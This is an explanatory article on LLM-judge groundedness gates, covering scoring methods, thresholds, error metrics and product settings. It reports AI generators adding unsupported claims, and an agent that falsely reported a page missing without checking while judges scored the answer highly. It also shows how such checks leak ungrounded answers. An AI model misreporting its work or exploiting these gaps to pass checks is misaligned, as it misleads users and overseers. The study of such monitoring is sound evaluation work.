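# Blocking ungrounded answers with an LLM judge: scores, thresholds and why each combination of model and judge must be measured

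## What a groundedness gate does

A groundedness gate automatically compares each answer from an AI system with the documents or records it should be based on, and blocks answers that those sources do not support. In many gates, a second AI model makes the comparison. Gates are typically used in customer support and in medicine, where a fluent but invented answer can harm patients.

A customer asks an online shop's support assistant how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The assistant's software finds the shop's returns policy, which allows returns within 30 days, and passes it to the model that writes the reply. The model writes, "You can return your shoes within 60 days." A second model then receives the policy and the reply, and scores the reply 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shop has set the minimum at 0.8, so the software blocks the reply and either sends the customer a standard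 message or transfers her to a member of staff.

### Generator, evidence and judge

Both models in the shop are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to write plausible text. An LLM learns only from the public data available when its makers trained it, so it cannot be relied on for one shop's current policy. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. As Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes it, the system searches for relevant material and puts it into the model's prompt along with the question.

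This helps but does not eliminate the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) reports that LLMs given the right documents still add unsupported details, misrepresent the documents and sometimes contradict them. The 60-day answer contradicts its source.

In other systems the evidence comes from tools. An agent is an LLM that works in steps and can call other software. If the customer asks whether she can still return a particular order, an agent might look up the delivery date in the shop's database before it answers. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, describes agents that investigate computer outages. Their reports mix things a tool has measured ("CPU utilisation on node X exceeded 95%") with things the model has inferred, such as the likely cause of a slowdown, and readers cannot tell which is which. Kamelhar therefore gives the judge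 the raw tool outputs as well as the report. The groundedness checks in two commercial products, Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* and Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, can also take their evidence from the results of tool calls.

The generator is the model or agent that writes the answers, including its prompt and retrieval set-up, since changing any of these can change the answers. The evidence is the documents, tool results or records the generator received. The judge is the model that scores the answer against the evidence, including its version, prompt and settings. Some judges return a number and others a yes or no, and some first split the answer into separate claims.

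### Grounded, faithful, true

An answer is grounded when the evidence supports every factual claim in it. It is faithful when it reproduces what the evidence contains without contradicting, adding to or strengthening it. Suppose the shop's policy is that staff "may" accept late returns of faulty goods. An answer that promises staff will accept them is unfaithful because it strengthens the policy, and ungrounded because nothing in the evidence supports an unconditional promise.

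Because an answer so often has both properties or neither, toolmakers seldom distinguish between the two terms. The faithfulness score in Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* is the share of an answer's claims that have support. Ragas' *Faithfulness* defines a response as faithful if the retrieved context supports all its claims, which is groundedness under another name. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, call much the same thing "adherence". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this lack of standard terms among the obstacles to comparing rates of hallucination (the field's loose term for false or unsupported model output) across studies.

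A loose definition of groundedness can affect scores a lot. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested several ways of finding documents for a medical question-answering system and measured faithfulness with DeepEval. Average scores ran from 0.893 to 0.902 with documents and rose to 0.978 without them. The paper explains that DeepEval penalizes only claims that contradict the context, and no claim can contradict an empty context. Under a definition that requires the context to support each claim, the same answers would have been ungrounded.

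Groundedness is also different from truth. Suppose the shop extended its returns period to 45 days last month, but nobody replaced the old policy in the assistant's document store. A gate that works perfectly will block the true answer, "You have 45 days", because the judge has only the old policy to check against. It will pass "You have 30 days", which is grounded but false. Microsoft blurs this distinction by describing ungrounded output as "non-factual or inaccurate" relative to the source, although it does warn operators to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

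Researchers who label answers face the same difficulty. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes two rules for labeling an answer a hallucination. Under the faithfulness rule, one claim without support in the reference is enough. Under the factual-correctness rule, a claim must be untrue or contradict the reference. An answer that adds a correct detail missing from the reference is a hallucination only under the first rule, so it can have opposite labels in two datasets. The annotators of FaithBench, a collection of model-written summaries that Tamber and colleagues use, labeled such details "Benign" if they were absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. When Tamber and colleagues ran their judge on the 84 summaries with this label, it passed 50 and flagged 34. The faithfulness rule is probably right for a shop, since a plausible detail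 from general knowledge may well be another shop's policy.

Groundedness also doesn't measure whether an answer is complete or relevant. One of Microsoft's sample records contains a 30-day returns policy and a rule that gift items qualify for store credit only. A reply that gives the 30-day limit and omits the gift rule is fully grounded, but it is of little use to someone returning a gift.

### Runtime gates and release gates

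A gate is the rule that turns the judge's score into a decision to deliver the answer, block it, try again or pass it to a person. The threshold is the score below which the gate blocks. The shop uses a runtime gate, which decides on each answer before the customer sees it. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a commercial runtime gate. In its example, the operator sets the threshold at 0.7, and the product blocks any response that scores lower and can show a prepared message instead.

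A release gate applies to a whole version of the system. Before the shop puts a new model into its assistant, it can test the model on a fixed set of questions and refuse the release if too many answers fail. Microsoft's *Configure Pre-Deployment Groundedness Evaluations* distinguishes runtime detection, which is meant to catch single failures, from evaluation over hundreds or thousands of test cases, which checks overall quality. Zeloni and colleagues built a release gate for an IT consulting firm. It can promote a version, block it, send it to manual review or mark it as impossible to evaluate.

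Both kinds of gate use the same judge scores, so the judge's mistakes affect both. A mistake at runtime affects one customer, while mistakes in a release gate add up to a wrong estimate of the new version's quality.

### Four outcomes and how to count them

An answer is either grounded or not, and the gate either blocks it or lets it pass. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 answers by hand, find 100 ungrounded, and then look up whether the gate blocked each answer.

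| | Gate blocks | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers | 80 (correct) | 20 (leaks) | 100 |
| Grounded answers | 45 (false blocks) | 855 (correct) | 900 |

A false block is a grounded answer that the gate blocks, and the false-block rate is the share of grounded answers it blocks, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. A leak is an ungrounded answer that the gate lets through, and the leak rate is the share of ungrounded answers it lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all answers that are ungrounded before any gate acts, here 10%. Raising the threshold generally reduces leaks but increases false blocks.

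Statisticians' names for the four cells depend on which class is called "positive". A false positive is a false block if "positive" means ungrounded, but a leak if it means grounded. Both conventions are in use, which is a good reason to avoid the terms.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor guide. The gate in the table is right 93.5% of the time, but a gate that passed every answer would be right 90% of the time. Three other measures are more informative.

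Youden's J is 1 minus the false-block rate minus the leak rate, so the shop's gate has a J of 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75. A perfect gate has a J of 1. A gate that blocks everything has a J of zero, because it has no leaks but a false-block rate of 100%. A gate that decides at random also has a J of zero. A negative J means that the gate blocks a larger share of grounded answers than of ungrounded ones.

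Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that LLM judges should be chosen by J. They compare two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% violated a rule. The first missed 24% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.61. The second missed 43% and wrongly flagged 8%, for a J of 0.49. The second judge still has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses are harmless.

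J also matters for a release gate. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between two versions is the true difference multiplied by J. If a new version of the shop's assistant raised the base rate from 10% to 14%, and the error rates stayed as they are in the table, the share of blocked answers would rise from 12.5% to 15.5%, so a real decline of four points would look like three.

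The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the agreement between the gate's decisions and the human labels at one threshold. It runs from −1, where every decision is wrong, through 0, no better than chance, to 1, where every decision is right. Multiply the two correct cells of the table, subtract the product of the two wrong cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

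MCC = (80 × 855 − 20 × 45) / √(100 × 900 × 125 × 875) ≈ 0.68

Unlike J, MCC changes with the base rate. If the error rates stay at 5% and 20% but only 20 of the 1,000 answers are ungrounded, J stays at 0.75 while MCC falls to about 0.43, because 49 of the 65 answers the gate now blocks are grounded. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, prefer MCC because it is high only when decisions to block and decisions to pass are both usually right. Collot and colleagues want a measure that stays the same when the mix of answers changes. Which is better depends on the use, and an operator who has both error rates and the base rate can calculate either.

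AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen grounded answer scores above a randomly chosen ungrounded one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. If three grounded answers score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and two ungrounded ones score 0.70 and 0.30, the grounded answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

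### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

With a threshold of 0.8, those five scores lead to one false block and no leaks. If a second judge scores every answer exactly 0.2 lower, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the best answer now scores 0.70 and the gate blocks all five. The false-block rate rises from one in three to three in three, although the threshold is unchanged.

Real judges differ by more than a constant offset in their scores. Zeloni and colleagues had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o, score the same 1,200 answers, and compared the scores with a public benchmark's reference labels. The AUROC was 0.603 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.783 for GPT-4o. The weaker judge's replies were well formed and its explanations plausible, so nothing in its output revealed that it was weaker. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a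 new version of the same judge can score the same answers differently. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that the newer version is not necessarily harsher.

The gate's error rates also depend on which model generates the answers. AWS sells its check in two tiers, and the stricter one gives lower scores to answers with reasonable inferences or conversational phrasing. Suppose the shop replaces a terse generator ("Returns: 30 days") with a chatty one that adds a friendly opening and works out that shoes delivered on 1 June can be returned until 1 July. Both answers are sound, but the second is likely to score lower on the stricter tier. If it falls below the threshold, the new generator has raised the false-block rate. A new generator may also make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to spot, in which case the base rate falls while the leak rate rises.

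The error rates depend on the combination of generator, judge and threshold. An operator who copies a threshold of 0.8 from someone else's configuration can't assume the same error rates, and one who measured the rates last year may have replaced the generator or the judge since. The operator then needs to know how far the rates have moved, and whether the change can be detected before customers notice it. Zeloni and colleagues treat a judge's test results as void once the judge's model or version changes. Their rule does not include a change of generator, though that can also change both rates.

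## How a judge turns an answer into a score

Many judges check an answer one claim at a time. The best-known example is the faithfulness score in RAGAS (Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment), the toolkit spelled Ragas above. RAGAS collects the evidence, splits the answer into claims, decides whether the evidence supports each claim, and combines the verdicts into one number.

### Scoring claim by claim

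The judge should receive everything the generator received and nothing more. If a shop's chatbot has the opening hours in its system prompt but the judge receives only the retrieved returns policy, the judge will mark a correct answer about opening hours as unsupported. If the judge receives documents that the generator didn't receive, it can pass an answer that the generator guessed correctly.

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) prints the prompts for the next two steps. An LLM first receives the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements. It then receives the evidence and the statements, and writes a brief explanation followed by Yes or No for each statement. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) adds a separate parser, which extracts the verdicts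 from the LLM's text so that software can count them. In its example, Einstein spent his childhood in Germany according to the evidence, so statements that mention Barcelona or Spain fail.

The score is then a simple ratio:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) illustrates the formula with a question about the side effects of aspirin. The retrieved text lists stomach irritation, bleeding, a higher risk of kidney problems in high doses and, rarely, allergic reactions. Suppose a generator gives an answer with these five claims:

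1. Aspirin may cause stomach irritation.
2. It may cause bleeding.
3. In high doses, it can increase the risk of kidney problems.
4. Allergic reactions are a rare side effect.
5. Aspirin does not interact with blood-thinning drugs.

The evidence supports the first four claims, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would just let the answer through. The fifth claim is false, and a patient on blood thinners who believed it could bleed dangerously. If the fifth claim instead gave the wrong year for when aspirin first went on sale (1905 rather than 1899), the score would still be 0.8, because the formula weights every claim equally.

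The same mistake also costs less in a longer answer. With one false claim among n, the score is 1 − 1/n.

| Claims in the answer | Score with one false claim | Gate with a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | blocks |
| 2 | 0.50 | blocks |
| 4 | 0.75 | blocks |
| 5 | 0.80 | delivers |
| 10 | 0.90 | delivers |

A ten-claim answer can contain two false claims and still pass. An operator who can't accept any false claim could raise the threshold to 1, but then one mistaken verdict would block a sound answer. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will block about 10% of sound five-claim answers and 18% of sound ten-claim answers.

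The number of claims also depends on which judge splits the answer. "Aspirin does not interact with warfarin or heparin" can be one claim or two. Counting it as two lowers the score from 4/5 to 4/6, or 0.67, although the answer's text is the same.

The score also depends on what counts as support. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares ordinary retrieval with a wiki that an LLM wrote from the same research documents. Its scorer could label a claim supported, partial or unsupported. Two people checked 100 of the claims and agreed on 94. One labeled 78 claims supported and the other 82, while the scorer labeled only 32 supported in its first run. If partial support counts as no support, the same claims would score about 0.8 using the people's labels and 0.32 using the scorer's.

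### One rating for the whole answer

A judge can also rate the whole answer, without splitting it into claims, against a rubric that briefly describes what each score means. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) uses a rubric that gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. An answer with one unsupported claim out of ten therefore gets the same score as an answer with nine. *UQLM* (2025) describes a software package for scoring the correctness of LLM answers, which offers scales with two, three or five steps and one that allows any value from 0 to 1. On the five-step scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), thresholds of 0.76, 0.8 and 1 all block every answer that scores below 1.

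Ratings on a finer scale can follow human opinion closely. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asks its judge for any number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the evidence supports every factual claim. Two experts also rated 50 of the answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and 0.83 with the judge's, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But correlation, like AUROC, doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount, so an operator can't use it to set the threshold.

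Whole-answer ratings and claim counts can also rank systems differently. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* scored its answers both ways. On one group of questions, ordinary retrieval scored 2 points higher than the wiki on the groundedness rubric, but the wiki had a larger share of supported claims, 51.9% to 36.8%. Those percentages come from only 27 and 19 claims, so the reversal may be partly chance. But the two methods also measure different things, because the claim count left out uncited claims and gave long answers more weight.

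Rubric scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, where one response in each pair was already known to be preferred. Two of the larger judges gave even the less preferred responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1%. The judges rated general quality without a reference text, so these figures may not carry over exactly to groundedness.

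A threshold is hard to adjust when many answers get the same score. If 60% of a shop's answers score exactly 8 out of 10, a threshold of 8 lets all of them through and a threshold of 9 blocks them all, so no threshold can block only the worst of them.

The ratings also varied from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every response ten times, with its usual random word choice switched on. A single rating matched the judge's most frequent rating 70–80% of the time for the most consistent judges, but only 40–50% for the least consistent. An answer near the threshold can therefore pass on one run and fail on the next. Turning off random word choice makes the ratings more repeatable, but they still bunch together.

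How badly scores bunch depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), LLMs rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave nearly everything a score close to 10. With two other prompts, the GPT-OSS judges ranked the solutions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.9, but the scale of their scores changed. Rewording a judge's prompt can therefore move answers across a gate's fixed threshold even when the judge gets no better or worse at telling good answers from bad.

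### Reading the judge's probabilities

A judge that answers only yes or no leaves nothing for a threshold to adjust. However, before an LLM writes a word, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) turns these probabilities into a score:

P(yes) = probability of all "yes" tokens / probability of all "yes" and "no" tokens

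Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.30, and everything else 0.10. P(yes) is then 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. The most likely verdict is "yes", the same as for an answer with a P(yes) of 0.99. An operator who can see the probabilities can deliver the 0.99 answer and block the 0.67 one. This works only if the judge's provider returns token probabilities, and some providers return them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

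The same method can make ratings finer. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that true scores of 3.6 and 4.4 both become 4 when a judge must print a whole number. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, can recover the difference. For example, a judge that would most likely print 4 has an average of 3.6 if it gives "3" a probability of 0.4 and "4" a probability of 0.6, but an average of 4.4 if it gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4.

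Girrbach and colleagues found that both kinds of probability score were usually at least as good as printed ratings for picking the better of two responses, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy. But P(yes) was mostly close to 0 or 1, and it matched graded human ratings less well than the weighted averages did. When most scores are near 0 or 1, moving a threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes very few decisions.

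A smooth score isn't necessarily an accurate probability. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 44 benchmarks for failures in AI systems, including six on hallucination. Asking a single general question gave a median AUROC of 0.886. Using only Jev's top answer from a list of options, without its probabilities, made the ranking worse on 28 benchmarks and better on two.

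Jev's probabilities were less useful with a fixed cut-off. Within a typical benchmark, its average probability of failure differed from the actual failure rate by 0.125. Choosing the threshold from ten labelled examples, instead of using 0.5, raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793. F1 is high only when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The improvement came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On benchmarks with validated labels, 0.5 did slightly better.

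### Trained detectors and labelled examples

Some judges are small models trained only to detect unsupported text. Many are based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. As *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes it, the detector takes the evidence as the premise and a claim from the answer as the hypothesis, and returns the probability that the claim follows. This score is continuous, but it still depends on finding the right evidence and splitting the answer into claims well.

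Tamber and colleagues tested several detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of grounded answers passed and the share of ungrounded answers caught. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J. Guessing has a J of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a detector with 110 million parameters | 67.1% | 65.8% |
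| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a detector with 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o, a general LLM | 73.0% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o's whole-summary result is for the better of two prompts and corresponds to a J of about 0.55. Splitting the summaries into claims helped HHEM slightly but made the other two worse, so claim-by-claim scoring is not always more accurate. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may do better. The small detectors can still be competitive on material like their training data. Kamelhar compared HHEM with a RAGAS judge running on the newer GPT-5.4, using 200 claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset. HHEM was right on 86% and RAGAS on 88%, but HHEM had an advantage because its training included FEVER.

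Cherif tested six detection methods on answers from language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including an LLM judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. A gate that used such a score would block more good answers than bad ones at any threshold. A quick check against labelled answers would reveal the problem.

Tamber and colleagues also built FaithJudge, which shows an LLM judge examples of human labelling. They tested it on FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten labelled summaries each. To judge one summary, the LLM receives the other nine summaries of the same article, with the passages people marked as hallucinations and the labels they chose. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples.

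Used as a gate, FaithJudge would have passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, a leak rate of 19%, and blocked 27 of the 203 consistent ones, a false-block rate of 13%. These figures exclude summaries that annotators labelled benign or questionable, so they describe the clearer cases. With more examples, FaithJudge caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms.

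FaithJudge needs labelled answers about the same source, so it suits a release gate that reuses the same questions and documents. A runtime gate could use it for the shop's returns policy, which hundreds of customers ask about, but not for a document that nobody has asked about before. FaithJudge returns a verdict, so an operator can't tune it with a threshold unless the judge's probabilities are available.

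### When the evidence is a record of tool calls

If the judge doesn't receive the record of an agent's tool calls and their results, it can assess only whether the answer sounds plausible.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from a simulated company. An agent was asked whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on 2 March 2026 in Confluence, the company's document system. The agent said no and described what it had found instead. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two LLM judges, without the record. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and credited the agent with checking all Confluence activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Both scores would pass a threshold of 0.8.

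GroundEval itself uses no LLM judge. It compares the answer with the known facts, and the record with a list of places the agent should have searched. The answer scored 0.000 and the search 0.273. For questions about whether something is missing, GroundEval gives the answer a weight of 0.3 and the search 0.7, so the combined score was 0.191. The judges had no way of checking the answer, so this single case shows why a judge needs the record. It doesn't show how well the same judges would have done with it.

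In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked agents where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code, and gathered 1,917 usable runs. They checked each answer in two ways. A fixed rule required every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear somewhere in the tools' output. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the question, the full record of the run and the answer, and decided whether the record supported every factual claim.

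The rule classified 20.9% of the answers as grounded and the judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of runs, but two methods that randomly rejected answers at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, because both would reject most answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient: it accepts only answers that pass the rule, and rejects some of those. Their figures contradict this. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the rule, the two would have disagreed only on the 14.5% of runs that passed the rule but were rejected by the judge, and agreed on the other 85.5%. They agreed on only 77.6%, which implies that in about 4% of all runs the judge accepted an answer that the rule had rejected. These make up more than half of the answers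 the judge accepted.

Some disagreement is expected, because the rule passes an answer that names a real function and a real file but wrongly says the function is in that file, and it rejects a correct figure in an unfamiliar format. Neither method measures whether an answer is correct. With the default prompt, about half of the answers from Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger agents, were correct but failed the rule, probably because the model had learned about these public projects in training.

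Kamelhar's system, GSAR, returns to scoring claim by claim but gives different claims different weights. Its judge places each claim in one of four classes. A claim can be grounded, ungrounded, contradicted, or complementary, which means that it offers another possible explanation without conflicting with the rest. The weight depends on the type of evidence behind the claim, from 1.00 for a direct match with a tool's output down to 0.60 for an inference. Kamelhar works through a report on a computer fault:

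| Claim | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| CPU use on node X reached 97% at 14:02 | grounded | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped at the same time | grounded | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely cause | ungrounded | 0.60 |
| A regional network problem is also plausible | complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | contradicted | 0.60 |

The score is the total weight of grounded and complementary claims, divided by the total weight of all claims, with contradicted claims counted at half weight:

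(1.00 + 0.95 + 0.85) / (1.00 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 2.80 / 3.70 ≈ 0.76

This is just under GSAR's threshold for delivery. RAGAS would give the same report 0.4, or 0.6 if its judge accepted the network explanation.

Weighting by evidence is sensible, since a measurement is better evidence than a guess, but the formula has two odd effects. A contradicted claim counts half as much against the score as an ungrounded one of the same type. If the log hadn't recorded how long the overload lasted, the last claim would have been ungrounded instead of contradicted, and the score would have fallen to 0.70. The weights also make no difference when every claim is grounded, so a report made entirely of supported inferences scores 1.

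Kamelhar suggests that operators with strict requirements could reduce the weight of inferences towards zero. In this formula, that would make the check less strict, because a claim with no weight also drops out of the denominator. With a weight of zero, the example report would score 2.80/2.80 = 1, even though it still contains unsupported and contradicted claims.

The complementary class can also let unsupported claims through. When Kamelhar ran GSAR on 200 FEVER claims with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, it approved 100 of them, but only 18 when complementary claims counted as ungrounded. Kamelhar presents this as evidence that the class is useful, but the judge had put 44% of the claims that FEVER labels "not enough info" into it. An operator who wants to block every unsupported claim would count those approvals as leaks.

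### Hard cases

Some kinds of answer are difficult for every design, usually because nobody has told the judge how to treat them.

**Dropped qualifiers.** Suppose the evidence is that aspirin can increase the risk of kidney problems in high doses. An answer that omits "in high doses" makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports, and a judge that looks for matching words can easily miss this. Splitting the answer into claims can also remove the qualifier, and the judge then rejects a claim that the generator never made.

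*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) tells its judge to count wording that is weaker or less certain than the source as supported, and wording that is stronger or more certain as fabricated. This rule is easy to apply, but weaker wording can also mislead. If the shop's policy says it will refund faulty shoes, the answer "we may refund faulty shoes" passes but could discourage a customer from asking for a refund.

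Arithmetic can produce a correct figure that appears nowhere in the evidence. For example, a customer paid £79.90, the return fee is £4.95, and the assistant tells her that she will get £74.95 back. Elkoussy and Perez's rule would reject this answer. An LLM judge can accept it, but only if it does the subtraction correctly and its prompt allows calculated figures. In an agent, the simplest solution is probably to do the calculation with a tool, so that £74.95 appears in the record.

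Groundedness applies only to factual claims, so advice such as "Keep the box until you're sure the shoes fit" shouldn't count toward the score. But a splitter may turn it into a claim, which the judge then marks as unsupported. If the rest of the answer has two supported claims, the score drops from 2/2 to 2/3, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 blocks a good reply.

Medical advice is harder to score because it often contains a factual claim. "See a doctor if the bleeding doesn't stop" implies that prolonged bleeding is dangerous, which the retrieved text may not mention. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* has a separate class for statements that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. The operator still has to decide whether answers in that class should pass. A shop can reasonably allow harmless suggestions, while a hospital may want every recommendation to come from its own guidelines.

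An answer such as "I don't have that information" makes no claims, so the RAGAS formula becomes 0/0 and the software needs a default score. GSAR uses 0.5, which a threshold of 0.8 would block. Elkoussy and Perez's rule passes such answers automatically, since they contain no names or numbers to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told their agents to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers passed the rule, but for the two larger models most of the extra passes were refusals. At runtime, blocking a refusal may do little harm, because the prepared message that replaces it is probably similar. In a release gate, counting refusals as failures can make a new version that refuses when it lacks evidence look worse than one that answers anyway.

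Statements about what the evidence lacks can also inflate a score. Kamelhar asked a model to write summaries that went beyond their evidence, and compared GSAR's scores for 50 of them with grades from a separate LLM. The correlation was −0.24, so summaries with higher scores tended to get slightly lower grades, though the sample is too small to rule out a correlation of zero. According to Kamelhar, the judge often counted true statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, with a weight of 0.70, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained invented claims.

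An agent's answer that "there is no such record" is a factual claim, and an empty search result supports it only if the agent searched in the right place. Flynt tested an agent on 39 questions about whether something had happened or was missing, and its searches scored only 0.421 on average. To check such a claim, the judge needs information about where the agent should have looked as well as where it did.

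## How the score becomes a decision

The shop's gate blocks any answer that scores below 0.8. The operator also has to decide what the customer gets instead, whether the generator may try again, and what happens when the judge returns no usable score.

### What to do with a failing answer

The simplest replacement for a blocked answer is a prepared message, which AWS's product can send. A Google Cloud customer-service product instead shows relevant passages from the retrieved sources. A customer who asked about returns would read the policy itself, which is less convenient than an answer but contains nothing invented.

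Some software repairs the answer. Microsoft's groundedness detection has an optional correction feature, still in preview, that rewrites the unsupported part to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, the source is "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%" and the answer gives 5%. The corrected text is "The interest rate is 4.5%." This fixes the number but leaves out the date, so a customer could mistake an old rate for today's. A repaired answer should go through the judge again.

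The software can also delete the claims that failed and deliver the rest. The generator doesn't have to try again, but the remaining text can mislead. Suppose the assistant writes, "You can return the shoes within 30 days. You will need the original box." If the judge wrongly rejects the second sentence, the customer won't see it and may throw away the box and lose her refund.

Passing blocked answers to staff avoids these problems but takes time. The shop's gate blocks 125 of every 1,000 answers. At 10,000 answers a day, staff would have to read 1,250, and 450 of those would be fine.

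Several products can also record a failing score and deliver the answer anyway. This is a good way to start because the operator can see what the gate would have blocked before any customer is affected. In AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, each check returns the score, the threshold and the action taken. An operator who stores these can later work out which answers a different threshold would have blocked.

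Blocking works only if the customer hasn't already read the answer. Many assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it, and AWS warns that the user may then see an irrelevant reply before the check marks it. An assistant can instead hold the reply until the judge has finished. The wait can be short. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* reports that its own check takes less than half a second.

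### Thresholds in current products

Products express the threshold on very different scales. The table covers AWS, Microsoft, three Google services, LiteLLM and Rasa. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a check in a gateway that forwards requests to many models. Rivera's *Evidence and relevance checks for Rasa agent replies* explains the test engine of Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots. Two of the Google settings come from Google Cloud's *Data store tool settings* and *GroundingSpec*.

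| Product | Scale | Default threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: Amazon Bedrock | 0 to 1, threshold at most 0.99 | none stated | prepared message, or report only |
| LiteLLM | 0 to 100 | 80 | error instead of the answer, or log only |
| Microsoft: groundedness evaluator | 1 to 5 | 3 | test case fails |
| Microsoft: groundedness detection | grounded or ungrounded | no threshold | operator decides; optional correction |
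| Google Cloud: Dialogflow CX | five levels, very low to very high | none stated | answer not returned |
| Google Cloud: Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience | 1 to 5 | none stated | relevant passages only |
| Google Cloud: GroundingSpec | "low" or "high" | no filter | answer filtered out |
| Rivera: Rasa | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | test fails |

The default thresholds are only starting points. Rivera describes Rasa's 0.5 as a placeholder, and AWS suggests 0.7 for conversational answers on the less strict of its two tiers. Microsoft's threshold of 3 is the middle of its scale, and LiteLLM's 80 is much nearer the top of its scale, but nobody can tell which of the two blocks more without labelled answers.

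Bedrock has separate thresholds for grounding and relevance, and an answer must reach both. In AWS's example, a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies that the capital of the UK is London. The source supports this, so the answer is grounded, but the relevance check should block it. An operator who counts that block as a grounding error will overestimate the grounding check's false-block rate. If an operator updates a Bedrock guardrail without naming the tier, the guardrail returns to the stricter tier but keeps its old thresholds, even though that tier scores answers differently.

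LiteLLM's judge is general-purpose, so the operator has to add groundedness as a criterion. The overall score is a weighted average, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Suppose the shop gives groundedness a weight of 60% and tone 40%. An answer that scores 70 for groundedness and 100 for tone gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82, and passes the default threshold of 80. Checking groundedness separately avoids this.

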